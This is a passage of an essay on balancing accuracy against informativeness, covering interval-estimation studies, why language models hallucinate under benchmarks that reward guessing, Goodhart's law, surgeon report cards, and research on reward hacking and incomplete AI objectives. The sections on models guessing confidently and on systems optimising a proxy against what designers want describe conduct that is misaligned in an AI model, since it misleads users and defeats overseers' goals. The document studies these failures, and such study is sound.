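A rule of this form rewards neither vagueness nor false precision. If someone's central guesses are wrong by *e* on average, the expected penalty for a range of width *g* is *e*/*g* + α ln *g*, which is smallest when *g* = *e*/α. The best width is therefore proportional to the expected error. If α is 1, the two are equal. If errors also follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a person who followed the rule perfectly would give ranges that contain the truth only 31 per cent of the time.

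People's own estimates fit this pattern fairly well. In the first study in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 44 University of Chicago students answered 42 questions as if a friend had asked them in conversation. For a historical date, they could mark a century, a decade or some other period, or write down the exact year. Their answers contained the truth 55 per cent of the time, or 46 per cent excluding the cases in which they circled the whole scale. The most exact answers were right 56 per cent of the time. If the students had answered every question that exactly, only 5 per cent of their answers would have been right, so they evidently gave vaguer answers when they knew less.

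In the second study, 43 people had to give ranges that they were 95 per cent sure contained the truth. Their ranges were not significantly wider than those in the conversational study, and only 43 per cent of them contained the truth. To reach 95 per cent, the typical participant would have had to make their ranges 17 times as wide, and even the best would have had to make them five times as wide.

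Psychologists usually take results like this as evidence of overconfidence. *The Case for Overconfidence is Overstated*, an essay by the philosopher Kevin Dorst with Matthew Mandelkern, argues that people may instead be making reasonable guesses. Someone asked who would win the Republican nomination might say "Trump" even though "Trump or DeSantis" was more likely to be right, because the shorter answer tells the listener more. The argument is supported by the finding that people are less overconfident when they judge how likely a ready-made range is to contain the truth than when they produce their own. But participants who were told to be 95 per cent sure, and were right less than half the time, did not follow their instructions. The trade-off between being right and being informative may explain why, but a listener who took the 95 per cent literally would still be badly misled.

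A comment on the essay points out that it is difficult to pay people to do better. If they are rewarded when their ranges contain the truth, they widen the ranges, and rewarding narrowness too requires a rate of exchange between width and accuracy. The stated level of confidence can supply that rate. Suppose the penalty for a range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the truth. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the penalty and removes 20 if the truth lies above the new limit. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance that the truth lies there is more than 5 per cent. The same holds for lowering the lower limit, so the best range leaves out 5 per cent at each end and contains the truth 90 per cent of the time.

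By this score, the narrow estimate of United Nations membership has a penalty of 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and the wide one has a penalty of 250, so the participants' preference for the narrow one was sound. For ranges meant to be 95 per cent certain, the penalty for a miss is 40 times the distance. The narrow estimate's penalty then rises to 370, and the wide one is better.

People may not always prefer narrow ranges. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) suggests that a wide forecast looks less informative when the forecaster makes it but may look better afterwards, because it covered more of the possible outcomes. On this account, people treat a result just outside the range as quite different from one just inside it, so a weather forecaster might seem more correct if she widened her temperature range. Yaniv and Foster also showed people the true answer when asking them to judge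 estimates, which makes the disagreement harder to explain. It may depend on the width of the ranges, since widening a forecast by a few degrees loses little information, while a range of 50 to 300 hardly answers the question.

People can trade precision for accuracy only if some answer is both likely enough to be right and precise enough to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that when people knew little, they often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they could be as vague as they liked. They apparently preferred a doubtful answer to a useless one, and the option to say "don't know", when available, let them avoid both.

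### Why language models guess

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a large body of existing text. Such programs often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none gave the right title or year. They also asked another model for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

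They argue that some errors of this kind would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. A program can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday appears once or never in the text, other people's birthdays don't help the program work it out. A model trained to produce likely text will produce a date that looks like a birthday.

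Models rarely say "I don't know", even after developers have trained them further to give good answers. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests developers use to compare models. Most widely used tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an expected *p* points and declining earns none, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. The same is true for a student taking an exam that counts only right answers. But students learn outside the exam that bluffing has bad consequences, while developers keep adjusting their models to do well on these tests.

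OpenAI, the company where most of the paper's authors worked, published a comparison with it in September 2025. It used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for earlier models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | **24%** | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | **26%** | 52% |

The usual score, which counts only right answers, ranks o4-mini first, though it made nearly three times as many errors as the other model. With a penalty of *c* points for each error, o4-mini scores 24 − 75*c* and the other model scores 22 − 26*c*, so any penalty above about 0.04 points puts the other model first. The comparison doesn't show that the usual score caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differed in many other ways.

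If each error subtracted a whole point, both models would score below zero, at −51 and −4, and a program that declined every question would beat them. Such a program would also have beaten nearly all the models first evaluated on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions that the company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025. The test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. Declining every question therefore scores zero, though it would earn a perfect score if only errors counted. Only three of the models in the original evaluation scored above zero, and the best of them scored 4.8. Newer models soon did better.

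An earlier test, TruthfulQA (2021), counted an answer as truthful if it stated nothing false. A model could meet that standard by always declining to comment, so the test scored informativeness separately.

### Announcing the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose giving each question a confidence target *t*. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). This penalty makes *t* the belief threshold when *R* is 1. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Negative marking corresponds to a target of 1/*k*, and Koriat and Goldsmith's heavier penalty of 10 corresponds to a target of about 0.91.

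"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that developers build penalties for wrong answers into the tests that already decide a model's reputation, because a separate test for hallucinations would have little effect while all the others still rewarded guessing. Announcing the penalty also matters. Koriat and Goldsmith's students could decide how confident they had to be before answering because they knew the penalty for an error. If the penalty is hidden, a model that judges its own answers well may still lose points by misjudging the examiner's preferences.

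Someone still has to choose the confidence target *t*, and no single value suits both a pub quiz and a question about the dose of a drug. Testers can address this by asking the same questions at several values of *t*. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy should decline more often as *t* rises, and the answers it gives at 0.75 but withholds at 0.9 should be right between 75 and 90 per cent of the time.

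A more serious difficulty is that a penalty for wrong answers gives a model an incentive to decline but not the ability to detect when it should. The students who faced deceptive questions had been told the penalty and still lost money. A model trained on thousands of pages that repeat a common misconception may also answer wrongly despite a penalty. The score also combines the ability to answer correctly with the ability to detect likely errors, so a low score may reflect a weakness in either. Koriat and Goldsmith separated these abilities by making people answer every question on one test and letting them decline questions on the other. The same could be done for models with little extra work.

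The score also doesn't reflect much of what a model could report about its confidence. With a target of 0.75, an answer held with 0.76 confidence and one held with 0.99 earn the same score if they are right. Asking for a probability and using a strictly proper scoring rule would distinguish them. But most people find a plain "I don't know" easier to use than a probability, and it is unclear how to attach one probability to a page of text with many claims.

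Users may not want a cautious model. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that people would quickly abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30 per cent of their questions. The participants who preferred 140 to 150 over 50 to 300 give his prediction some support, since people do seem to accept some error in return for information. But those participants could see that the narrow range was nearly right. A person who asks for a dissertation title doesn't know the real one, so she cannot see how far an invented title is from it.

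A model could give a partial answer instead of inventing a title or declining to answer, such as that the dissertation was about computer science and dates from around 2000. This answer doesn't fit well into a scheme that marks every response as right, wrong or "I don't know". An examiner who wants the exact title will mark it as declining, while one who only checks for falsehoods will give it full marks, but would also give full marks to the much safer answer that the dissertation had a title.

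## How trivial satisfaction differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes a statistical relationship that breaks down when someone tries to exploit it. A goal can have a trivial solution without any such relationship, so the law doesn't explain why believing nothing meets the goal of never believing a falsehood. Believing nothing does combine a good score with a poor result, as do the cases people often use the law to explain, such as guessing on a test that counts only right answers, or a target for schools or hospitals that backfires.

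### Goodhart's claim and Strathern's wording

The law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. His *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a paper he gave at a 1975 conference in Sydney, discusses the troubles that followed when the British authorities changed their approach to monetary management in 1971. Goodhart claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something.

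*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post written in the first person as if by Goodhart, describes the law's origin. Central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more manageable target, so each tended to choose the measure of the money supply with the steadiest relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom would have disturbed them anyway, but the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had targeted. The post calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. It suggests that a target gives people a reason to change their behaviour, and gives the authorities a reason to claim success.

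The regularities Goodhart had in mind were real rather than spurious, but Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that they depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data are collected.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being good once people turn it into a target. Her article, *'Improving ratings'*, is about the auditing of British universities, where auditors looked less at students' education than at what institutions provided for it. Her wording applies far beyond monetary policy, but it also makes it easy to forget that, for Goodhart, the measure had to be good to begin with.

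### Four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants and acknowledge that these don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest scores also selects for luck and other irrelevant factors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height is correlated with ability, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to stand out as much in ability as they do in height. Suppose a score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Someone who scores 2 points above average then has an expected ability only 1 point above average. Manheim and Garrabrant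 say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* suggests that it is the easiest variant to deal with, using Bayesian reasoning. Both can be right, because a coach can predict the shortfall and allow for it without eliminating it.

The *extremal* variant occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, wind speed increases with height near the ground, but this changes higher in the atmosphere. Someone who relied on measurements from near the ground to choose sites by height would eventually misjudge their wind speed.

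In the *causal* variant, acting on the measure changes its relationship with the goal. A planner may correctly predict the wind at a site and then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

The *adversarial* variant involves other people with goals of their own. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, so there would be more tails to sell.

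### Where believing nothing differs

Rat tails in Hanoi were only a proxy for fewer rats, so a better measure would have helped. If the authorities could have counted the city's living rats and paid for any reduction, catchers would have earned nothing by releasing rats. Avoiding false beliefs, by contrast, is part of what people want from inquiry, and even a perfect count of false beliefs would give the best possible score to someone who believed nothing.

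Believing nothing also takes no skill and achieves a perfect score immediately, whereas Goodhart failures usually get worse as people push harder on the measure. In the example of ability and luck, the expected gap between score and ability is 1 point for someone who scores 2 points above average, and 3 points for someone who scores 6 above. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, which describes how often very large discrepancies occur. If these are fairly common, the highest scores may mostly reflect them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work by dropping the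 assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

Pressure can still matter for trivial solutions, because people need a reason to care about the score. A surgeon has little reason to turn away seriously ill patients until somebody publishes her patients' death rate, but after that she needs no ingenuity to do it.

Finally, a goal can be met trivially even if its criterion was never correlated with anything valuable. A person who believes nothing avoids every falsehood, whether the working historians who make the fewest errors have the best judgement or know the least. If they have the best judgement, believing nothing may also be an extremal Goodhart effect, since a person without beliefs is far outside the range in which that correlation holds, but the correlation doesn't explain the perfect score.

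In both failures, the score leaves out something people value. The bounty didn't account for the rats that ran off without their tails, and a count of false beliefs leaves out the truths that someone never learned. Such an omission does harm when people can improve the score in ways that worsen whatever is missing from it.

### A hundred patients

The same decision can be an example of both failures. Suppose 100 patients need heart surgery. For ninety of them, the risk of death is 1 per cent with the operation and 10 per cent without it. The other ten are much sicker, and their risk is 20 per cent with the operation and 60 per cent without it. Everyone is better off having surgery, but the hospital's record includes only deaths among patients who had it.

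| Policy | Expected deaths among all 100 | Expected deaths on record | Recorded death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on all 100 | **2.9** | 2.9 | 2.9% |
| Refuse the ten sickest | 6.9 | 0.9 | 1% |
| Operate only on the ten sickest | 11 | 2 | 20% |
| Operate on nobody | 15 | **0** | none |

Of the ten sickest patients, six can be expected to die without surgery and two with it, so refusing them removes two expected deaths from the record but adds four to the real total. These patients also have the most to gain, because the operation lowers their risk by 40 percentage points, compared with 9 for the others. A surgeon who operated only on them would have by far the worst recorded rate, although she would save four more lives than one who operated on nobody.

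Operating on nobody is the null option, and refusing the ten narrows the domain. In both cases patients care about the criterion itself, since they want to survive surgery. But if a health department publishes the rate to show how skilled surgeons are, the rate is also a proxy for skill. When some surgeons refuse difficult patients and others don't, the rate stops reflecting their skill, which is an adversarial Goodhart effect.

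To prevent this, a health department can compare a surgeon's deaths with the number predicted for patients like hers. An average surgeon could expect to lose 2.9 patients if she operated on everyone and 0.9 if she refused the ten sickest, so refusing them would not make her look better. However, the analysts can only adjust for differences they can see. Suppose the ten sickest patients look the same in the records, but the surgeon can tell that five have a 10 per cent risk and five have a 30 per cent risk. If she refuses only the last five, the formula predicts 1.9 deaths, but she can expect 1.4. She will seem about a quarter better than average without being any more skilled.

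### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York and Pennsylvania tried something similar in the early 1990s. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. That November, Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons. Both states adjusted the rates for risk.

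*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even when death rates are adjusted for patients' risk. Surgeons may know things about their patients that analysts cannot see. Weaker surgeons can look almost as good as better ones by treating healthy people, on whom skill makes less difference. And since the rates often come from small samples, a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation, so she may refuse risky patients even if the adjustment is right on average.

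To test this, they compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere in the United States from 1987 to 1994. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The records covered about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million people admitted with a heart attack. They included the heart-attack patients because surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who is in that group. They measured how ill patients already were by their hospital spending in the year before admission.

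Surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Between 1990 and 1994, bypass patients' average spending before surgery fell by 7 per cent there and barely changed elsewhere. After adjusting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the report cards made the average bypass patient 4 to 5 per cent less ill by their measures. Heart-attack patients did not become healthier. The share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point.

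Results for heart-attack patients, most of whom did not have bypass surgery, were much less encouraging. The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points. Patients count as sicker if they had been in hospital during the previous year. The first figure in each pair is based on New York's report cards taking effect in 1991, and the second on 1993.

| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
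|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 / +1.4 | +0.2 / −0.1 |
| Angioplasty, which widens a blocked artery | −1.7 / −1.0 | −1.5 / −1.7 |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 / −0.2 | +2.1 / +2.1 |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | −0.2 / −0.1 | +0.4 / +0.4 |
| Death | +0.4 / +0.1 | +0.4 / +0.8 |

Of the four figures for deaths, only the rise of 0.8 points among sicker patients was statistically significant. The increase in heart failure among sicker patients is clearer, and is large compared with an overall rate of about 9 per cent. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

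Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements in care, but they looked only at people who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths when they also looked only at surgery patients, and attributed it to the healthier mix of patients. The hypothetical hospital shows how this can happen: refusing ten patients lowers its recorded death rate, even though more people die.

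The real surgeons did not behave exactly like the hypothetical ones. Sicker heart-attack patients had bypass surgery about as often as before, and the mix changed mainly because surgeons operated on more healthy people. No surgeon could stay in practice by operating on no one. The decline in angioplasty does not fully explain the harm, because heart failure among sicker patients rose by more than angioplasty fell. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became slower and more cautious about invasive treatment in general. They found that fewer patients had bypass surgery or angioplasty within a day of admission, but they could not observe every change in medical practice.

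Their estimates also assume that nothing else changed heart care in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. They tested this partly by comparing the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. In that comparison, sicker patients did have bypass surgery less often, by about one percentage point, and their heart failure still increased, though by less. The rise in hospital costs was no longer statistically significant.

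Surveys of doctors and patients gave conflicting results. In one, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said it had become harder to place severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on decisions. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) adds that patients also use report cards to choose surgeons, so it is hard to tell whether surgeons are selecting patients or patients are selecting surgeons.

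Some of that choosing may have been useful. Teaching hospitals in the two states treated a growing share of the sickest heart-attack patients, which is consistent with report cards helping such patients find better care. The study covers at most four years after publication began, and over a longer period poor surgeons might have improved or stopped operating. Dranove and colleagues therefore do not reject report cards in general, but suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, not just those who have an operation. In the hypothetical case, that would give death rates of 2.9 per cent for operating on everyone, 6.9 per cent for refusing the ten and 15 per cent for operating on nobody, which ranks the policies correctly.

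### Rewarding one of several tasks

Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation of why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers would respond to bonuses.

Suppose a teacher divides her time between drilling pupils for tests and teaching them to reason. The school can measure only the results of the drilling. She is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, finds any further hours increasingly unpleasant, and doesn't mind how she divides her time. The value of her teaching is the hours she spends on drilling multiplied by the hours she spends on reasoning, so neither is any use without the other.

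With a fixed wage, the teacher will follow the school's request to spend 20 hours on drill and 20 on reasoning, so her teaching is worth 20 × 20 = 400. Now suppose the school adds a small bonus for test results. Only drill earns her extra money, so she spends all her time on it. She may even work a 41st hour, but her teaching is then worth 41 × 0 = 0. The school does best to pay no bonus, even though its tests measure drill perfectly.

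Such an extreme result requires that the school cannot measure the reasoning, the pupils cannot do without it, and an hour of either task is equally tiring for the teacher. If she cared about reasoning herself, a small bonus would have a smaller effect. If reasoning were useful but not essential, some bonus might be worth paying.

She must also be willing to work without a bonus. If she preferred to be idle, she would take a fixed wage and do nothing, so removing the bonus would only replace one failure with another.

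### Leaving out part of what people want

Contracts rarely state everything an employer wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests that the economics of incomplete contracts could help people who set objectives for AI systems. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a model in which the objective is incomplete. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's score covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot cannot increase one attribute without reducing another.

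They illustrate the model with a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of the outcome is the sum of the four amounts, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's score counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being:

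| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

At first, the system improves both its score and the total value by shifting resources towards revenue and engagement. If it continues, its score keeps rising, but the designers end up worse off than when they started.

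Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. Second, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, a robot that keeps raising its score will eventually push the total value below any given level, however low. The main condition for this second result is, roughly, that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

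From the highest-scoring state that the person still finds acceptable, the robot can reduce an attribute the score omits and use the resources to increase one the score counts. The new state scores higher, so it cannot be acceptable to the person.

In this model, revenue and engagement are part of what the designers want, and the system measures both perfectly. A Goodhart failure can therefore happen without a proxy measure, which weakens one of the contrasts with believing nothing. The two still differ in how much optimisation they need, since the system did good before it did harm.

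The model also has a trivial solution. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person switch the robot off at regular intervals and ask what she should do if she judges each plan by its worst possible outcome. The robot might gain a tiny amount on its score by causing an enormous loss in something the score omits. Her best choice is therefore to switch it off immediately, which avoids any loss and achieves nothing. They call this result unsatisfying and unsurprising. To improve on it, they assume that the robot never wastes resources, so any loss in an omitted attribute at least comes with a gain in one the score includes.

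### When nobody can exploit a proxy

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to pursue a proxy however hard one pushes. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. This is a demanding condition, as a simple choice between three treatments shows:

| Treatment | Proxy | True value |
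|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

The proxy ranks the treatments correctly, so if a hospital has to give everyone the same treatment, a higher proxy score always means a better result. But suppose the hospital may also choose at random, and gives each patient A or C with equal probability. The expected proxy score and the expected true value are both 5. Switching everyone to B then raises the proxy score to 9 but lowers the true value to 1.

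Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general if people can choose among all policies, including random ones. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. If people can choose only among non-random policies, or from a finite list, useful unhackable proxies always exist, as with the three treatments without random choice.

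A proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable because no change of policy can raise the score. It meets the definition vacuously and gives no guidance about which policy to choose.

The definition of hackability covers trivial solutions as well as Goodhart failures, because it requires neither strong optimisation nor an earlier correlation between the score and the goal. For example, suppose a historian with 9,700 true beliefs and 300 false ones gives them all up. Her score for avoiding error improves but she loses what she knew, so the score is hackable.

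*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition of reward hacking. The proxy must be correlated with the true goal under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs only when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy does. This definition excludes some trivial solutions. People who hold more beliefs often know more but also make more mistakes, so having few false beliefs may not correlate with knowledge, and the number of false beliefs would then not qualify as a proxy.

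Whether a policy counts as hacking can also depend on the base policy it is compared with. If the recorded death rate qualifies as a proxy, refusing the ten sickest patients is hacking compared with operating on everyone, because expected deaths rise from 2.9 to 6.9, but it is an improvement compared with operating on nobody.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in a method for correcting faulty proxies. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy according to a corrected proxy does no worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is useful for preventing harm, but a policy that copied the reference policy would also satisfy it.

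## Ways to state a trade-off, and objections to trading

Adding a second criterion helps only if people know how to choose when the two criteria conflict. Suppose a school can afford one of three encyclopedias, and reviewers have checked every article:

| Encyclopedia | Accurate articles | Inaccurate articles |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 100 | 0 |
| Medium | 300 | 40 |
| Large | 700 | 60 |

None of the three beats another on both counts. They make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options for which any alternative that is better on one criterion is worse on the other. Buying nothing is not on it, because Brief also has no inaccurate articles and has 100 accurate ones. But if Brief had even one inaccurate article, buying nothing would join the frontier, since every encyclopedia would then have more errors. Keeping only the options on the frontier therefore doesn't always rule out the null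 option.

### Weights and limits

The simplest way to choose is a weighted sum, such as the number of accurate articles minus *c* times the number of inaccurate ones. Someone has to supply the exchange rate *c*. Large wins if *c* is below 10, and Brief wins if it is above 10. At exactly 10, Large and Brief tie at 100 points, and Medium scores −100.

No value of *c* makes Medium the best, although a school could reasonably want it. Mathematicians call a frontier with a dent like this non-convex. If the school could use Large for half its subjects and Brief for the other half, it would have about 400 accurate articles and 30 inaccurate ones, which is better than Medium on both counts. A weighted sum can therefore rule out a good compromise when people have to pick one option, but not when they can mix them.

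The school can reach the compromise by setting a constraint. If it allows at most 50 inaccurate articles and then wants as many accurate ones as possible, it will buy Medium. The recommendation to maximise sharpness subject to calibration has the same form.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson made this approach standard for testing hypotheses. In the usual version, a researcher limits the rate of false positives, which is how often the test rejects a hypothesis that is true. Within that limit she looks for the test with the greatest *power*, which is how often it rejects the hypothesis when a particular rival is true. Suppose she tosses a coin 16 times to test whether it is fair, and the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time:

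| Test | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Never reject | 0% | 0% |
| Ignore the tosses and reject at random 5% of the time | 5% | 5% |
| Reject after 12 or more heads | 3.8% | 80% |
| Reject after 11 or more heads | 10.5% | 92% |

A limit of 5 per cent allows the first three tests, and power then rules out the two that make no use of the coin. In 1933 Neyman and Pearson proved that the most powerful test rejects the hypothesis when the result is sufficiently more probable under the rival. Twelve heads are 7.2 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, while eleven are only 1.8 times as probable. (To use up the whole 5 per cent, the researcher would also reject in about one in six of the cases with exactly 11 heads.)

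The method needs a limit above zero. A fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so the only test with no false positives is the trivial one that never rejects. A fixed limit can also be too high. With 1,000 tosses, the researcher could reject at 650 or more heads and hardly ever make either mistake. If she instead maximises power within a 5 per cent limit, she will still reject one fair coin in twenty, for a negligible gain in power.

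### Putting error first

Strict priority seems to need no number. The school would choose the encyclopedia with the fewest inaccurate articles and count accurate articles only to break a tie. That is sensible here because Brief has no mistakes. But when every belief carries some risk, the person who believes nothing has the lowest expected number of errors and nobody ties with her, so the number of truths never matters. Putting truth first has the opposite result, favoring the person who believes everything.

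Giving strict priority to avoiding error can still work when some answers carry no risk. Computer scientists have studied how often that happens for *classifiers*, programs that sort cases into two kinds. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) surveys classifiers that may abstain. One approach, called KWIK for "Knows What It Knows", requires a program to make no mistakes and limits how often it may abstain.

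Suppose there are a million rules for sorting the cases, and exactly one is correct. The program answers only when all the rules that fit the evidence so far agree. Otherwise it abstains, learns the right answer, and discards the rules that got it wrong. Each abstention removes at least one rule, so the program abstains at most 999,999 times.

Allowing one mistake lowers this limit to 2,000. The program takes a vote among the remaining rules and goes with the majority if the minority is at most 1,000. If the majority is wrong, the correct rule is in the minority, so at most 1,000 candidates are left and the program returns to the strict method. If the minority is larger than 1,000, the program abstains, and learning the answer removes more than 1,000 rules. The program can abstain this way fewer than 1,000 times before the candidates run out. In general, with *N* rules and *k* permitted mistakes,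 the limit is (*k* + 1)*N*^(1/(*k*+1)), which is 300 abstentions for two mistakes.

These limits describe the worst case, which can be quite ordinary. For example, a learner might have to find which of 1,024 codes opens a safe by considering them one at a time. Always answering "this isn't the code" leads to at most one mistake, but a learner who must never be wrong may have to abstain 1,023 times.

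Sometimes a program that must be certain before it answers never answers. Balsubramani describes a problem in which cases of one kind lie along a curved arc and cases of the other kind lie along a second arc. A straight line between the arcs would sort every case correctly. But the program has seen only finitely many points, and because the arcs are curved, some other straight line fits all those points but puts the next one on the wrong side. The program can't rule out that line, so it almost certainly abstains on every new case. Strict priority then leads to the null option in a problem that a slightly less cautious program could solve easily.

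### The curve of error against coverage

Instead of choosing one balance at the start, people can work out the lowest error available at each level of *coverage*, the share of cases they answer. Take the six claims from the discussion of belief thresholds, with credences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and answer the safest first:

| Claims answered | Coverage | Errors as a share of all six | Errors as a share of answers |
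|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| 2 | 33% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 67% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 100% | 17.7% | 17.7% |

The curve starts at zero error, where the person answers nothing, and becomes steeper as she moves on to riskier claims. If the error rate were all that mattered, she would never answer.

In *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, Balsubramani (2016) works out the trade-off between error and abstention for a program that combines the votes of several classifiers. Using rough estimates of each classifier's accuracy, the program minimizes its error under the worst set of right answers compatible with those estimates. The lowest error it can guarantee falls steadily as it abstains more often, and reaches zero when it abstains on everything.

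One way to choose a point on the curve is to set a penalty for each abstention, counting an error as 1. The program should then answer when its chance of error is below that penalty. With a penalty of 0.25, the person with six claims would answer four, as with a threshold of 0.75. The program abstains on every case when the penalty is zero, and never needs to abstain when it is one half, because a random guess between two kinds is wrong only half the time.

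Another way to state the trade-off is to cap the share of abstentions. Balsubramani proves that varying the cap gives the same curve as varying the penalty for abstaining. This curve has no dent like the one in the encyclopedia example, because the program can mix any two points by abstaining at random. He introduces the cap because there may be no clear way to choose the penalty. The cap also has to be chosen, but sometimes circumstances set it. For example, a doctor who can refer only ten patients a week to a specialist can leave at most ten a week for someone else to diagnose.

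The penalty for abstaining is also the average loss of a program that never answers. In Balsubramani's small experiments, a basic version of his method had an average loss of 0.20 on one dataset when the penalty was 0.2, so to two decimal places it did no better than such a program. On a mushroom dataset its loss was 0.01, so the method was useful there.

### Settling for enough

All these methods select the option that is best under some description. *Satisficing* means accepting any option that is good enough. *A Satisficing Theory of Epistemic Justification* (Pils, 2022) applies the idea to rules for forming beliefs. On this theory, a set of rules is justified if following it achieves enough epistemic value, such as true belief without too much error, and how much is enough depends on the practical context. A belief is justified if it follows a justified set of rules.

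The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing to people who lack the information to find the best option. Pils also allows people to settle for less when they know something better is available, just as someone may buy their mother a present they know isn't the best possible one.

He argues that demanding the maximum asks too much of people. His example is that some physicists of Einstein's time kept false beliefs although the evidence, properly interpreted, counted against them. It seems harsh to call them all irrational for falling short of Einstein. The example is not decisive, because someone who favours maximising could reply that those beliefs were unjustified but that nobody should blame the physicists for holding them.

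Satisficing rules out believing nothing only if value is measured by the number of truths believed and the required amount is above zero. If value meant freedom from error, believing nothing would be more than good enough. Pils also requires the set of rules to be complete. A rule against believing contradictions probably does some good, but a person could obey it and still believe that the earth is flat.

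A low requirement can also let in beliefs that lose value. With the six claims, a true belief worth 1 and a false one costing 3, consider rules of the form "believe every claim above a certain credence":

| Claims believed | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.36 |
| 4 | **2.56** |
| 5 | 2.36 |
| 6 | 1.76 |

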